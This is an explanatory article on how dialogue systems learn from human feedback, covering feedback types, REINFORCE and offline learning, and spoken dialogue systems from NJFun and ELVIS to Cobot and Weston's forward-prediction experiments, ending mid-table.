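# Learning from human feedback in dialogue systems: teaching, corrections and ratings

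## What a conversational system can learn from the people who use it

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people, by voice or in writing. Learning from human feedback means improving such a program using its users' ratings, corrections and explanations, as well as the satisfaction or annoyance that shows in what they do next. Researchers began training telephone services this way in the late 1990s. Question-answering and translation systems followed in the 2010s, and developers now use human feedback to train large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

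A system can learn much more from some reactions than from others, as one exchange about a film shows. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk write questions about films and comment on a bot's answers. When asked who wrote the story of the film *Coraline*, the bot answered "fantasy". The human teacher replied that this was a genre, not a writer's name, and that Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman would have been a better answer.

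### Kinds of feedback

That reply contains a hint and a correction, which is far more than most users offer. The table shows seven kinds of feedback on the same mistake. Only the hint and the correction come from the real exchange.

| Feedback | What it would look like here | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One click | "Fantasy" was a bad answer |
| Star rating | One star out of five | How bad it was, on this person's scale |
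| Comparison | The person picks "Neil Gaiman" over "fantasy" | Which of the two is better |
| Correction | "Neil Gaiman" | A right answer |
| Hint | "That is a genre" | What sort of answer to look for |
| Rephrased question | "Who is the author of *Coraline*?" | The first answer probably missed the point |
| Leaving | The person closes the window | The conversation ended |

People give explicit feedback when they judge a response on purpose, through clicks, stars, choices, corrections or hints. When they rephrase a question or leave, the feedback is implicit, and the developer has to infer their judgement from what they did.

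Forms of feedback differ greatly in how much information they carry. The film database in the experiment held about 75,000 entities, so identifying one of them takes about 16 bits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, and a five-star rating at most 2.3. A thumbs-down on "fantasy" rules out one candidate and leaves tens of thousands, while a thumbs-up on "Neil Gaiman" would have confirmed the correct answer. Ratings are therefore more useful to a system that is already right fairly often.

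Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much recent language models benefit from more detailed feedback. They had one model plant an error in good answers to difficult questions, then asked a model to repair the answers with varying amounts of help. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told the solution. The much stronger Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%. The models made these repairs without any training. The feedback was reliable by design, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comments on it, whereas feedback from real users may not be reliable.

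Few users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though it takes only one click. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) in nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The users who do rate are self-selected, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that they may rate mostly conversations that went notably well or badly. A missing rating is even harder to interpret. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that silence can sometimes count as agreement, but in the experiments of Li and colleagues a reward of zero could mean either a wrong answer or a missing reward.

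A rating also records what the person thought of the answer, which may differ from whether it was right. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct reply they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Anyone asking for a writer's name can see that "fantasy" is wrong, but a person who did not know the answer might well have clicked thumbs-up for "Roald Dahl", which would have been just as wrong. Unlike ordinary users, the teachers on Mechanical Turk had the correct answers in front of them.

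Star ratings capture degrees of quality, but they take more thought to give. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked students to rate translations. The students found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other, and individuals seemed to favour their own part of the scale. On the chat platform Chai, very few messages received one star, according to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

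Comparisons avoid the problem of each rater using a personal scale, but the rater has to read two answers. Researchers favour them partly on the assumption, noted in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. The translation raters found comparing only slightly easier, scoring its ease at 5.7 out of 10, against 4.8 for giving stars. Ties are also ambiguous, since "Fantasy" against "horror" and "Henry Selick" against "Neil Gaiman" both count as ties.

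A correction carries the most information but requires the most from the person, who has to know the answer. In a study of ten participants by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), *Correct Me If You Can*, correcting a machine-translated sentence took about five times as long as marking the wrong words in it. Participants also rewrote sentences that were already fine and missed errors that read smoothly. For example, one corrected sentence still contained "Caboano", the translation system's error for the program name cadnano. A hint takes less effort because the teacher doesn't have to supply the answer, but its value depends on whether the system can use the words. If a system reduces the hint "that is a genre" to a negative score, it learns only that its answer was wrong.

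Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages the user tried again with some clarification or comment, in 4.8% they repeated the request with nothing new, and in 1.25% they expressed praise or satisfaction. Such feedback is hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that requests are often vague, so a user who tries again may be clarifying the question more than criticizing the answer. For example, "Who wrote the story of *Coraline*?" could refer to the book or the film. They also found users praising a model for going along with harmful requests.

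A user leaving the conversation is the most ambiguous signal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) treats a user's departure as a sign that the last message was poor. That is a reasonable guess for small talk, but a person who has just learned who wrote *Coraline* has good reason to leave. Even in small talk, selecting replies that were likely to get a response raised the share of controversial messages from 17% with the original chatbot to 24.5%.

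### Policy, reward and gradient

To train on any of this, researchers need a formal description of the system. Let x be the conversation so far and y the reply. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply, here a neural network with adjustable weights. The network writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a whole reply is a product:

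π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Models that map one sequence of tokens to another are called sequence-to-sequence models. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) calculate that a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 100 positions gives 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs. That is roughly 10⁴⁴⁸ sequences, nearly all of them gibberish. People can rate only a tiny fraction of them, so developers usually start from a policy that has already learned from examples to produce sensible text.

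In supervised learning, someone supplies an example reply y*, and training adjusts the weights to increase log π(y* | x), the log-probability of that reply given the input x. A user's correction can serve as y*, but a thumbs-down only rates the reply the system gave. This kind of rating is called bandit feedback, because the system learns nothing about the replies it didn't give, just as a player choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, sees only what the chosen machine pays.

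With bandit feedback, training aims at the highest expected reward. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good the reply was, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and its expectation is

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), with the sum running over all replies y.

Nobody can compute a sum of 10⁴⁴⁸ terms. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates its gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) from a single reply drawn from the policy:

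∇J ≈ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This step uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over replies that the policy itself produces. The baseline b is an estimate of the reward expected regardless of the reply. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average, provided b does not depend on the reply, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the extra terms cancel. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy and lets the system learn directly from failures. If "fantasy" earns 0, the update is zero without a baseline, but a baseline of 0.3 makes that answer less likely. The simplest choice of b is the average of past rewards, but Li and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict it for each question.

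A further difficulty is that the whole reply shares one reward. If the bot had said "Neil Gaiman wrote it in 1950", a thumbs-down would make the correct name less likely along with the wrong date. Error markings avoid this by giving each token its own reward. *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer and Riezler, 2019) uses one formula for both corrections and markings, a weighted sum of token gradients. For a correction, the tokens come from the teacher's text and every weight is 1. For a marking, they come from the system's output, and the weight is 1 where the teacher approved the token and 0 elsewhere. REINFORCE has the same form, with r − b as the weight on every token.

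Longer conversations also require the value of a state, where the state is the conversation so far and its value is the total reward to expect from that point onward if the policy stays the same. A question such as "Do you mean the book or the film?" may bring no reward itself but still be a good move, because it makes a right answer more likely later. In the film experiment each conversation had a single answer, so the value of a state was the expected reward for that question, which is what the regression baseline predicts. Value functions also work within a sentence. Pang and colleagues describe earlier work in which one predicts a property of the finished reply, such as its length, from the part already written.

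### Learning online and offline

REINFORCE assumes that the rated replies come from the policy being trained, and online learning meets this assumption by design. In the protocol of *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017), the system receives an input, produces an output, gets feedback on it and updates before the next round. With human teachers, Li and colleagues found it easier to have the bot answer a large batch of questions before updating it than to update it after each one, and compared this to a teacher grading a whole test at once.

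Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of conversations, replies and rewards, without collecting more data during training. The system that produced the replies is called the logging policy, and it may be quite different from the policy being trained. Companies have good reason to train offline. Kreutzer and colleagues argue in their 2020 survey that updating a system directly from live users' feedback is too risky, since some of it is hostile or unrepresentative. They cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016.

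The log contains feedback only on replies that the logging policy, the system in use when the data was collected, produced. If a deployed bot always answers "fantasy" when asked who wrote *Coraline*, thumbs-down clicks will not reveal the right answer, however many there are. Statistical corrections can reweight the replies in the log, but they cannot supply a reward for an answer that never appeared. A human correction can fill the gap by adding an answer the bot never gave. A reward model, a second network trained on the existing feedback, can also help by predicting the reward of replies nobody has rated, though its predictions may be wrong.

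The distinction still applies in current practice. Jin and colleagues describe an offline version of their training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies prepared in advance, and an online version, which generates new candidate replies during training. In the online version, a reward model picks the better replies because no user is there to do it.

### Why translation and question answering belong here

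Much of the early evidence about learning from ratings and logs comes from machine translation. The mathematics is the same as for dialogue, with x as the source sentence and y as its translation. It also applies to semantic parsing, in which a system turns a question into a database query.

Translation studies usually report results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with one or more human reference translations. Higher is better, and the score includes a penalty for output that is too short. A good translation can still score poorly if its wording differs from the reference.

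BLEU also gave researchers a cheap substitute for a human rater. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) scored each output against a reference translation hidden from the learning algorithm, which received only the score. Translation quality still improved, although the algorithm had no more feedback than a system whose user gives a rating without an explanation. Unlike people, however, a simulated rater of this kind is perfectly consistent.

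Translation researchers faced several problems before chatbot developers did: raters who disagree, logs that lack variety, and inputs with many acceptable outputs. The last problem is worse in open conversation, since a remark can have far more good replies than a sentence has good translations. Most of the translation experiments treat each sentence separately, so they offer little evidence about conversations in which a reply's benefit appears only several turns later.

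## Spoken dialogue systems trained on task success and user satisfaction, 1997–2016

Telephone information services of the late 1990s faced this kind of delayed benefit whenever they asked callers to confirm what they had said. A question such as "Did you say Lambertville?" lengthens the call but can prevent a search for the wrong town. Speech recognisers made many mistakes, and designers disagreed about how often a system should ask such questions and how freely it should let callers speak. Designers usually built a few versions by hand and compared them.

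### Dialogue as a decision problem

In 1997 Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert proposed treating the design of a dialogue as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made step by step. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, or the lowest expected total penalty, over the whole dialogue.

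*Dialogue Systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Barzilay, 2004), works through the example of a system that needs a day and a month from the caller. The system has 411 states: 366 complete dates, 31 days without a month, 12 months without a day, a start state and an end state. It can ask for the day, the month or both at once, or it can end the call. It receives a penalty of Wᵢ for each action, Wₑ for each wrong value and W_f for each missing value. The speech recogniser gets a value wrong with probability p₁ after a question about one value and p₂ after a question about both.

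| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Close the call at once | Wᵢ + 2W_f |
| Ask for the whole date, then close | 2Wᵢ + 2p₂Wₑ |
| Ask for the day, then the month, then close | 3Wᵢ + 2p₁Wₑ |

Two simple questions are better than one combined question when p₂ − p₁ is greater than Wᵢ/2Wₑ, where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates for simple and combined questions, and Wᵢ and Wₑ are the penalties for each action and each error. If the penalty is 1 for an action and 10 for an error, the combined question's error rate has to be higher by more than five percentage points. With error rates of 5% and 15%, the total penalty is 4 for the simple questions and 5 for the combined question. If the error rate for simple questions is 12% instead, their total penalty rises to 5.4 and the combined question is better.

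Similar arithmetic gives a rule for when to confirm a value. Suppose the recogniser is right with probability c, a confirmation question always exposes an error, and one more question repairs it. The average penalty is 10(1 − c) for moving on without confirming and 1 + (1 − c) for confirming. The system should therefore confirm whenever c is below 8/9, or about 89%.

In a real service, nobody knows these probabilities beforehand. The system has to estimate them from calls, and an algorithm then computes the value of each action:

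Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, the sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Applying the equation repeatedly carries the reward at the end of a call back to earlier decisions, so the value of a confirmation question reflects a success several turns later.

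Training on real callers was expensive, so Levin and colleagues trained a travel-planning system on a simulated user. In Barzilay's account of such a system, the best strategy is to ask the user for constraints before searching the database and relax them if the search finds nothing.

### Satisfaction surveys as a source of reward

In the date example, the designer chooses the costs. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed estimating the weights of such costs from callers' judgements. Their framework assumes that satisfaction depends on how well the call accomplished its task and how much trouble it caused.

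Task success is the agreement between the details exchanged in the call and the correct ones, adjusted for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed agreement and P(E) the agreement expected by chance. The costs cᵢ can include the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. Callers also fill in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict their answers:

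Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The function N subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers to two train-timetable systems. System A confirmed each detail explicitly and had a κ of 0.78, while System B confirmed fewer details explicitly and had a κ of 0.56. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of −0.78. System B had the higher mean performance, 0.44 against −0.44, because its callers spent much less time on repairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

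PARADISE was an early reward model. As Walker and colleagues pointed out, once researchers have the weights, they no longer need to collect satisfaction ratings. Modern reward models take the text of a reply as input, whereas PARADISE uses a few measurements that the designer selects. Its success measure also ignores differences between correct answers, so finding a slow local train counts as much as finding an express. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as a common baseline but finds it poorly suited to more sophisticated chatbots.

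Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used such a function to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. In the training phase, 73 people made 219 calls to a version that chose at random between ways of leading the conversation, summarizing a folder and reading messages. The regression produced this reward:

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

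The regression explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and 38% on calls held out from the fit. Rejections, where ELVIS told the caller it had not understood, had a positive weight. This is odd, since a policy could in principle earn more reward by rejecting more of what callers said. A regression can predict satisfaction well on existing calls and still be a poor guide to what would make callers happier.

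The learned policy led callers through fixed questions instead of letting them take the initiative. Six new users tested it in 18 calls. Mean satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 40, was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training (p = 0.047). Callers who happened to get the system-led version in training had already averaged 28.9, so part of the gain may come from that choice alone rather than from the other learned choices. The test calls were also longer, at 369 seconds compared with 312 in training.

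In this reward, a task counted as complete if the caller said they had finished it. Walker could also check the meeting times and phone numbers that callers wrote down, but earlier results had indicated that callers' belief in their success predicted satisfaction better than the objective check did. A caller who left with the wrong meeting time but believed it was right would count as a success.

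### NJFun: better completion, unchanged ratings

NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, was trained on objective task success instead. It had to find out what activity a caller wanted, where, and at what time of day. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes the state of a call with seven variables, including the detail under discussion, the recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This gave 62 states. In 42 of them the system had two sensible actions, such as confirming or moving on, so there were 2⁴², or over four trillion, possible policies.

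During training, NJFun chose at random between the two actions, and the researchers worded its prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense. Fifty-four AT&T employees completed 311 calls. The reward was +1 if the final database query matched the assigned task exactly and −1 otherwise. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting, computed the best policy and tested it on 21 people in 124 calls.

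That policy opened with "How may I help you?" and generally became more directive when it had to ask again. It mostly asked users to confirm values recognised with low confidence, but the confidence level at which it stopped doing so differed between activity, place and time, so a single threshold like the 89% above could not have reproduced it.

| Measure | Training calls | Test calls | p-value |
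|---|---|---|---|
| Exact task completion (−1 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Caller's rating: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, just short of conventional statistical significance. Callers' ratings of the system did not measurably improve, at least in a sample of this size. Fewer callers gave very good or very bad ratings, and Singh and colleagues could not explain this shift.

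The gain also depended on callers' experience with the system. Task completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of each caller's six tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that was not statistically significant. Most of the training data came from people who had already used the system, so the policy may have suited experienced callers better than first-time ones.

The fitted model predicted that its policy would earn an average reward of 0.534, equivalent to completing 77% of calls, but the policy completed 64% in live use. This is likely because the algorithm chose the policy with the highest estimated reward using the same calls that supplied the estimates, so some of the policy's apparent advantage was luck.

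Random choices also made it possible to estimate a policy's performance from the training calls. Some calls happened to follow a given policy from start to finish, and their average reward was an unbiased estimate of how that policy would perform. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 such calls. The best hand-designed alternative, which always used open questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 over 11, but the difference was not significant. The estimates were noisy because few of the 311 calls matched any one policy. Without random choices, most policies would have had no matching calls.

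### Cobot and the decline of feedback

Cobot had no clear measure of success, unlike NJFun, whose callers had assigned tasks. Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met in virtual rooms to talk and play. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot* (2001), gave it nine actions, from which it chose one unprompted every few minutes. It could, for example, introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, start a word game called a roll call, or stay silent.

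Users could train Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also treated customary gestures, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker signals. The researchers feared that a few enthusiasts would dominate the training, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present.

Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. 218 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One of them, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total. Cobot learned almost no preference among the actions for most users, but for User M it learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, and its behaviour shifted noticeably whenever User M was in the room.

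Average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues suggested that people grew bored with actions that were no longer new, and that they stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, both gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. Two users are weak evidence for a general rule, but with any system trained this way, a developer who sees only that reward is falling cannot tell whether users are satisfied or bored.

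### Learning from a fixed set of calls

Cobot and NJFun both collected data by trying out actions on people. *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008) used only existing recordings. They came from COMMUNICATOR, a collection of 1,683 dialogues, with 125,388 recorded states, in which people called eight automated systems to book flights. The reward was 100 points if the caller completed the booking and another 100 if the caller believed they had, plus smaller amounts for questionnaire answers. The reward fell by one point for each system action, to favour short calls.

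This system had 74 actions, compared with NJFun's 62 states and two actions in each choice state, and it described the conversation in such detail that more than 10³⁸⁶ states were possible. In the data, 61% of the system's turns began in a state that occurred only once. The data were too sparse for counting transitions, so Henderson and colleagues estimated Q as a weighted sum of state features, which let them generalize across similar states. Neural task-oriented agents later took this generalization much further.

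The formula generalizes from a fixed record to give every action a value, including actions that no system ever took in a similar situation, and some of those values will be far too high. A system that chooses the action with the highest value therefore tends to choose overestimated ones. In live training, it would try such an action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but it can't do this when it learns from a fixed record.

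Henderson and colleagues combined two models to deal with this. A supervised model learned which actions the recorded systems had taken in each kind of state, which showed where there was enough data. They then used reinforcement learning to maximize reward within those regions. The KL penalty in later chat systems serves a similar purpose by helping to keep the trained policy close to the original model.

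The hybrid policy outperformed policies trained with only supervised learning or only reinforcement learning, and it scored 10% above the average policy of the original COMMUNICATOR systems. All these results came from simulated callers built from a different part of the same data. The score depended on how many details the system collected and confirmed and how many turns it took. Henderson and colleagues cite later work in which these measures correlated strongly with task completion by real users.

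### Uncertainty about what the caller said

All these systems treated the state of the dialogue as known, although a telephone system never knows for certain what the caller wants. NJFun kept one hypothesis about each detail, with a rough level of confidence. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps a probability for every possibility. These probabilities make up the belief state b, and the system updates them after each action a and each recognition result o:

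b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum carries the old beliefs forward, and the first factor gives more weight to goals that would make the new result likely. Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Lambertville or Morristown, and the recogniser picks the right name 70% of the time. If it reports "Lambertville", the probability of Lambertville rises to 0.70. A second "Lambertville" raises it to about 0.84, whereas "Morristown" would bring it back to 0.50. After that conflicting result, a system that kept only the latest result would switch to Morristown, while a POMDP system would ask again.

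This makes learning much harder. Beliefs vary continuously, so the system cannot keep a table of values for each one. Conventional algorithms needed far more dialogues than researchers could collect from people, so researchers used simulated users instead. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), objected that simulators are expensive to build and that training conditions then differ from live use.

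They used Gaussian processes to train a policy directly on human subjects. A Gaussian process predicts the value of a new case from similar cases already observed, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Each call therefore provides information about many similar beliefs, so training needs far fewer calls. Early experiments used very small state descriptions. *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) continued this work on learning directly from people with a POMDP system.

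Learning from live callers still requires a reward after each call. Researchers can check whether the system found the right thing when they assign the task, but in ordinary use only the caller knows what they wanted, and callers' ratings are noisy and tiresome to give. Su and colleagues therefore trained a reward model alongside the policy and asked for a rating only when the model's prediction was uncertain (*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2016).

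A neural network compressed each finished dialogue into a fixed-length vector, and a Gaussian process estimated the probability that the dialogue had succeeded, based on rated dialogues with similar vectors. If the estimate was uncertain, as it normally was for a dialogue unlike any rated before, the system asked the caller whether the dialogue had succeeded and used the answer to update both the reward model and the policy. If the estimate was confident, for example because the dialogue closely resembled many rated successes, the system used the prediction as the reward without asking.

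This method substantially reduced the number of ratings needed and limited the damage from noisy ones, since a single mistaken rating counts for less among many similar dialogues. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) later tested several ways of producing the dialogue vectors and found that reward estimation worked both offline and during live training. But averaging helps only with random mistakes. If callers consistently believe that a certain kind of failed call went well, the model will learn to predict success confidently for such calls, and the system will stop requesting ratings for them.

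## Teaching in words: learning from a teacher's replies, 2016–2017

All the systems above learned from numbers, which could be a caller's rating, a score for the finished task or a model's estimate of one. Callers also said informative things, such as "No, not Lambertville", but training reduced the whole call to a reward. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) proposed learning from whatever the other person says next, without anyone having to score it. Weston worked at Facebook AI Research, where Li and colleagues ran their film experiment with human teachers later the same year.

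### Ten simulated teachers

Weston built the first tests from two existing collections of questions. The bAbI collection consists of artificial reading exercises that pair a story of a few sentences ("Mary travelled to the kitchen") with a question such as "Where is Mary?" Weston used 1,000 of these questions for training and 1,000 for testing. MovieQA provided about 96,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions about films, and a database of about 85,000 facts.

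A program played the teacher in ten different ways. The reward in the table is a signal separate from the text, which Weston compares to a nod of the head.

| Task | What follows a wrong answer | Reward for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | No wrong answers: the learner observes an expert | None |
| 2. Yes or no | "No, that's incorrect" | Always |
| 3. Answer supplied | "No, the answer is kitchen" | Always |
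| 4. Hint | "No, they are downstairs" | Always |
| 5. Supporting fact | "No, because John moved to the bathroom" | Always |
| 6. Partial reward | "No, the answer is kitchen" | Half the time |
| 7. No reward | "No, the answer is kitchen" | Never |
| 8. Mixture | Tasks 1 and 2 combined | In the Task 2 part |
| 9. Asking for the answer | The answer, after "Can you help me?" | Always |
| 10. Asking for a fact | A relevant fact, after "Can you help me?" | Always |

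Task 6 comes closest to ordinary use, where people comment more often than they rate. Suppose the teacher asks who acted in *Licence to Kill* and the learner answers "Billy Madison", the title of another film. The teacher replies, "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton." When the learner correctly gives "drama" as the genre of *Saratoga Trunk*, the teacher says "Yes!" and adds a reward. When it correctly names *50 First Dates* as a film about Hawaii, the teacher says "Correct!" but gives no reward, so the answer earns zero, the same as the mistake about *Licence to Kill*.

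In Weston's experiments, a fixed program, not the learner, gave these answers. It was set to be right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time, and the learner trained on the record of the program's answers and the teacher's replies.

### Three learning rules

Weston and Li and colleagues both used a memory network, a neural network that looks up stored sentences before it answers. It represents the question as a vector (a list of numbers) by adding up the vectors of its words. It then compares this vector with those of the stored facts and earlier remarks, and adds in the most similar ones. After a few rounds of this, it has a vector u that combines the question with the relevant facts. Each candidate answer â has a vector of its own, y_â, and the network turns the match between the two into a probability:

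p(â) = exp(u · y_â) / Σ exp(u · y_k), with the sum running over all candidates k.

The network therefore picks an answer from a list rather than composing one. For the stories, the list held the answers in the training data. For the films, it held the words in the database entries retrieved for the question.

Reward-based imitation is the simplest of the three rules. It treats every rewarded answer as a correct example, increases log p(a) for that answer a, and discards everything else. Of the three film answers above, it would learn only from "drama". When the bot trains on its own answers, it also has to try new ones. It therefore answers at random with a small probability ε and otherwise gives its most probable answer.

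REINFORCE also uses the failures, because it makes answers that earn less than the baseline less likely. In Task 6 this sometimes penalises right answers, such as *50 First Dates*, which earned 0 and so would become less likely. These errors average out because right answers earn 0.5 on average and wrong ones earn 0, but they make learning noisier. REINFORCE explores by drawing answers from p(â), so it does not need a separate ε.

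Forward prediction, Weston's new rule, ignores rewards and trains the network to predict the teacher's reply. Li and colleagues describe it in three steps. First, the network computes p(â) as before, without knowing which answer the bot gave. It then forms a weighted average of all the candidates, with a mark on the answer a that the bot did give:

o = Σ p(â) · (y_â + β · 1[â = a])

Here β is a learned vector that serves as the mark, and 1[â = a] equals 1 for the bot's answer and 0 for every other candidate. Since the mark survives in only one term of the sum, the formula simplifies to

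o = Σ p(â) · y_â + p(a) · β

Finally, the network adds o to u and compares the result with a vector x_t for each reply t that the teacher might give:

P(t) = exp((u + o) · x_t) / Σ exp((u + o) · x_s), with the sum running over all possible replies s.

Training increases log P(t) for the reply that the teacher actually gave.

The two parts of o explain why this teaches the right answer. Suppose the network gives "Timothy Dalton" a probability of 0.6 and "Billy Madison" 0.01, and the bot has answered "Billy Madison". The mark β then has a weight of only 0.01. Such a low weight means the bot's answer was probably wrong, so the network can learn to predict a reply that begins with "No". The weighted average consists mostly of Dalton's vector, which resembles the vector of a reply containing his name, so "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" scores higher than the same sentence with another actor's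 name. If the network had favoured a different actor, it would have predicted the reply badly, and the gradient would have moved probability towards Dalton.

After training, the developer removes the layers that predict replies, and the bot answers with the candidate that has the highest p(â).

A network that learns by predicting the teacher's replies can improve even if the teacher only says yes or no. It gets no signal that "yes" is better than "no", but it can't predict which reply will come without learning which answers are right. Weston notes that the even spread of wrong answers in the record may have helped. When half of the program's mistakes on the story questions were the word "bathroom", accuracy with yes-or-no replies fell from 93% to 68%.

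### Results on fixed records

This table gives accuracy on the film questions, in per cent, when the program that produced the record was right half the time.

| Task | Imitate every answer | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | 80 | 80 | 24 | 77 |
| 2. Yes or no | 46 | 52 | 48 | 68 |
| 3. Answer supplied | 48 | 52 | 60 | 69 |
| 4. Hint | 47 | 51 | 58 | 70 |
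| 6. Partial reward | 48 | 49 | 60 | 70 |
| 7. No reward | 51 | 22 | 60 | 61 |

Forward prediction learned more from a corrected answer or a hint than from a plain yes or no, whereas reward-based imitation did equally well with all three because it does not use the words. The gap between the methods grew when the training dialogues had few correct answers or no rewards. When the dialogues came from a program set to answer correctly only 1% of the time, forward prediction still reached 58% on Task 6, while reward-based imitation fell to 24%. On the story questions without any rewards, forward prediction scored at least 98% at all three of the program's accuracy settings, compared with 20–29% for reward-based imitation, which had no rewarded answers to copy. Forward prediction does badly on Task 1 because the teacher does not reply there, which leaves nothing to predict.

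The combined method shares one network between the two rules and updates it with both. It had the highest average accuracy on the films at every level, but it left much of the information in the replies unused. In Task 3 the teacher always confirms or supplies the right answer, so the replies contain as much information as the expert's answers in Task 1. Yet the combined method scored 69% on Task 3, against 80% for plain imitation on Task 1. A reviewer made this point in the reports that NeurIPS (2016) published with the paper. The same reviewer considered reward-based imitation a weak baseline, because it discards "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" along with the mistake. The templates are so regular that a few lines of code could have copied the name from the correction and used it as an ordinary training example, but Weston did not test this.

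### Learning online and the collapse of forward prediction

Li and colleagues let the bot learn from its own answers. It began with random weights and answered the simulated teacher's questions, and they updated it after each batch of replies. With small batches, reward-based imitation could get stuck on a few answers that had earned rewards early on, so it needed random exploration. REINFORCE, which also learns from failures, did about as well as reward-based imitation with the best exploration rate (ε), so learning from failures brought no clear advantage. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the dissertation that retells these experiments, reports the same results but says that REINFORCE "does not perform competitively".

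The size of the batches made little difference. With large batches, most of the answers come from an older version of the policy, and researchers often correct for this mismatch, but Li and colleagues found that they could leave the correction out. They then treated the whole training set as one batch. The bot answered every question, trained on the replies until it stopped improving, and then answered them all again. The table shows its accuracy on the story questions under Task 6, in per cent, after each of six rounds.

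| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
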